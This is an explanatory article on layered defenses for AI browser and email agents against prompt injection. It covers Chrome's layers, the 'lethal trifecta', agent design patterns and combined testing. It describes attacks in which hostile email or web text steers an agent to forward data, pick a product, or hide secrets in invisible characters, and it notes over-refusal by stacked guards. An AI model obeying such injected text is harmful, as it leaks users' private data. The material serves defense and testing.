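| Injection classifier | The pages | Yes |
| Gating function | The task and the proposed origin | No |
| User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the action | No |
| Rule for web addresses | The proposed address | No |
| Confirmation before visiting sensitive sites | A fixed list of sites, then the user's answer | No |

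The browser also asks for confirmation before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. The agent tries to stop and ask before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message. Parker describes this step less firmly than the others, since the agent first has to recognize that the action is sensitive.

The table shows which layers are likely to fail together. A cleverly written page might fool both the planner and the classifier, because both read it. The critic is better protected because it doesn't see the page, but Google built it with Gemini, the same family of models as the planner. Yang's results suggest that two models will often misjudge the same action even when nobody is trying to persuade them, so withholding the page from the critic removes only one cause of shared failure.

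Protecting the critic this way also limits its information. If fake reviews lead the planner to choose a poor T-shirt, the metadata the critic sees may still describe a T-shirt being added to the cart, as the user asked.

Origins are also too coarse to separate safe from unsafe actions within a site. Suppose the budget email is in a webmail account and the user wants the agent to reply to it. The agent then needs read and write access to the mail site, so it can read the hostile sentence and forward the thread without leaving that site. The origin sets wouldn't block the forward, so the critic or the user would have to stop it.

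Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, which Parker explains as a way to learn how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Users therefore did not yet have the planned stricter separation between reading and writing. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limiting the agent to sites relevant to its task, but did not mention the two sets. It added controls for companies. Their rules against data leaks apply to the agent as well as the employee, the agent can't open data that the employee may not access, and the browser history marks pages that the agent visited in the background.

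Parker gives no attack success rates, so it is hard to say how well the combination works. Related evidence shows why the boundary matters. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. Ofonagoro's *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (2026) reports that malicious browser extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome and several other browsers. Keeping web content away from the critic does not protect against an attacker who already has software inside the browser.

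### Letting what the agent has read limit what it may do

Chrome's sets depend on the task, but an agent's permissions can also depend on what it has already read. Willison (2025) gives the best-known version of this approach in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

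A harness could apply this during a task with a simple rule:

may communicate outside ⇔ ¬(has read private data ∧ has read untrusted text)

The rule doesn't depend on judging whether a text is hostile, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that try to detect hostile text. Some are advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

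The three conditions are easy to meet by accident. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone can send mail to it, so an assistant that can read mail already meets two of them. An agent can meet the third without a tool for sending messages, because it can also leak data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Users who connect tools from different suppliers can meet all three without noticing, and no single supplier can prevent it.

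The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no way to reach the outside world could still obey an instruction to delete the mailbox. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the broader principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six agent designs that follow this principle, at least in part.

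| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included or left out |
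| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the planner handles the results only by name | Change the contents of those results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | Change the contents of values in the program |
| Context minimization | The harness deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion, if it came in the prompt |

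The patterns near the top restrict the agent more. An action selector can open the right settings page for a customer, but it can't summarize an email. With map-reduce, an agent can find this month's invoices among a thousand files and send them to the accounts department. At worst, a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice.

The safety of a restricted answer depends on its format. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could learn about outside software through a strict list of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a review with the same title, wonders whether 30 characters is short enough. A function could be called run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, which fits the limit and suggests a command that deletes files.

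One of the ten case studies in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper is an email and calendar assistant. They expect it to lose little usefulness if it plans its actions before reading any mail, since the content of a message should rarely decide what the assistant does. That is probably right for summaries and replies, but not for a user who wants meeting requests added to a calendar. They also describe an attack that this would not stop. When the user replies to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up other sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, so that even a careful user who read the reply before sending it would see nothing wrong.

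### A layered defense for the email assistant

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize the budget email and send the summary to a manager. The email thread contains the figures, along with the instruction to forward everything to an outside address. A full defense could work like this:

1. **Authority.** The harness gives the assistant tools to read one email, summarize it and send one message. It leaves out the tools for payments, deletion and web access.
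2. **Data.** The reading tool can open only the budget thread. A quarantined model with no tools writes the summary, and the planner handles it by name without reading it.
3. **Check on the call.** Ordinary code allows one message, to the manager's address in the company directory, with no copies or attachments. The text has to be the stored summary.
4. **Confirmation.** If the user has asked for something the rules don't cover, such as a copy to a new supplier, the harness shows the user the exact recipient and text.
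5. **Judgment.** The quarantined model's training leads it to treat the hostile sentence as part of the email and to summarize the figures correctly.

| Layer | What it stops | What it passes on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Payments, deletions and web requests | Misuse of the mail tools | The assistant gets stuck if it turns out to need another tool |
| Data | Leaks from the rest of the mailbox, and hostile text that steers the planner | A false or incomplete summary | An extra model call, and a planner that can't react to the email |
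| Check on the call | Messages to anyone else, hidden copies and attachments | A false summary sent to the right person | Someone has to write the rules and keep the directory accurate |
| Confirmation | Unusual messages that the user recognizes as wrong | Whatever a tired user approves | The user's time and attention |
| Judgment | Most attempts to distort the summary | The attempts that succeed | Some needless refusals |

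The forward would succeed only if the hostile sentence reached the planner despite the quarantine and the check on the call also contained a mistake. But an instruction to misstate the total gets past the first four layers, and only the model's judgment can stop it.

The assistant therefore has five layers on paper but only one against a false total. Designers should count the layers separately for each harm.

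The directory is a shared weak point. If the planner looks up the manager's address there and the check compares the message with the same entry, an attacker who can edit the entry can redirect the message and it will still pass the check. The assistant must not be able to edit the directory, and neither should anyone who can send the assistant an email.

Some requests undo most of this protection. In another example from the email case study, the user asks the assistant to reply with the information the sender wants, based on recent emails. The sender may be the attacker, so checking the recipient is useless, and the task requires all three parts of the trifecta. One option is to separate the hostile text from the private data. A quarantined model reads the email and picks the sender's question from a short list, such as a delivery date or a project's status. The user confirms the question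 and chooses which documents may be used to answer it. Another model, which has never read the email, then writes the reply from those documents, and ordinary code removes any invisible characters.

If the chosen documents contain no instructions of their own, this design prevents the hidden encoding, because the model that writes the reply has not read the attacker's instructions. However, it handles only questions on the list, and the user must decide each time. It also can't prevent a leak if the attacker openly asks for something confidential and the user agrees.

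### Which layer to design first

The example follows a design order that suits most agents. The designer first limits the agent's authority, then limits its data, then adds code to check its calls, and relies on the model's judgment for what remains. The order differs when the agent runs, because the model chooses a call before any code checks it.

Authority comes first because removing a tool is easy and simplifies the later work. If the assistant has no payment tool, nobody has to write rules about payments or test whether a malicious email can trigger one. Data comes next because the harness can't reliably undo a model's exposure to it. Once a model has read a password or a malicious instruction, every later step has to allow for that. Checks on calls come third because they take more work, since someone has to supply the facts they depend on, and because they are easier to write correctly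 when few tools and recipients remain. The model's judgment comes last because designers can't put a firm limit on how often it fails, so they should avoid relying on it for harms that a simpler mechanism could prevent.

A company that already has an agent may have good reason to start with checks on tool calls, because a check on the riskiest tool may prevent harm while a better architecture is still being built. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent and a similar system called FORGE work with an existing agent as it is, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild it. CaMeL also processes about 2.8 times as much input text.

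Where disclosure is the main danger, limits on what the agent can see should come first. An assistant that answers questions about hospital patients can do serious harm just by replying, so the most important decision is which records it can open.

The best case for starting with the model's judgment comes from open-ended work. Nobody can list in advance every command a coding agent will need, and users who have to approve each one soon stop reading them. In his 2026 notes on the trifecta, Willison observes that Anthropic is confident enough in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model reviews the commands, to make it the default. A model that resists more attacks also causes fewer denials and interruptions, which makes the other layers easier to tolerate. But starting with the model's judgment relies on one model to check another, the combination that did worst in Yang's test. This is much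 safer if the agent works on a copy of the project without passwords or open network access, though that means limiting its authority and data first.

### How to test a combination

Testing each layer separately can be very misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked their defenses as a single system, using attacks that adapted to it. One of the seven defenses, a guard model that classifies requests and responses, provided nearly all the protection, so they repeated the test without it. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

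| What the attack faced | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The chat model with no defense | 74% |
| The guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven layers | 2% |
| The strongest of the other six layers alone | 65% |
| The six layers without the guard, as predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The six layers without the guard, attacked together | 57% |

The stack looked excellent with the guard in place, which hid how little the other six layers contributed. The prediction of 47% counted the requests that had defeated all six layers in separate attacks. The real system was weaker than predicted, and more than half of the expected improvement over the strongest single layer disappeared. The guard was also less dependable than it looked, letting through 19% instead of 3% under a different kind of attack.

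The seven layers together also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Adding up the refusals from separate tests would have predicted 60. No layer had refused the other 23 on its own, but some layers change the prompt, which alters what later layers receive. The tests used jailbreak attacks on small, older chat models without tools, and harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so the exact figures don't carry over to current agents, but the method of testing layers together as well as separately does.

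For an agent with five layers, a tester can run the same tasks with no defense, with all five layers, and with each layer removed in turn. That takes 7 configurations, compared with 32 for every combination. If removing a layer changes nothing, either the other layers already cover those attacks or the attacks are too weak to show the difference. To tell which, the tester can also remove the strongest layer, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, or replace the model with a script that always requests the harmful action. The script shows how much protection is left when the model's judgment fails completely.

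The attacker needs to adapt to each configuration, since an attack designed for the full system may test a smaller one poorly. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and tries optimizing the hostile text against the check, making untrusted data look trusted, persuading the user to approve an action, and probing for side channels. They would measure how often the attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it interrupts the user, and how much extra computing it needs. For the email assistant, the attacks should try to make it report a false total as well as forward a message, because a test that checks only where messages go would miss false summaries.

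The tester also has to decide what counts as stopping an attack. One of the judges in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as stopped and 9.8% if they did not, and five of the study's conclusions depended on this choice. The lower figure is fair only if someone reads the referrals and usually refuses the dangerous ones.

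Results can also change without anyone changing the defense. For one judge, Yang requested a particular model but received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In most of those, the switch showed up only in a log of which model had answered. Testers should therefore record the model version for every call and repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the policy changes. Google similarly tests Chrome with automated attacks from simulated malicious sites, and uses the attacks' success rate to catch engineering changes that weaken the defense.
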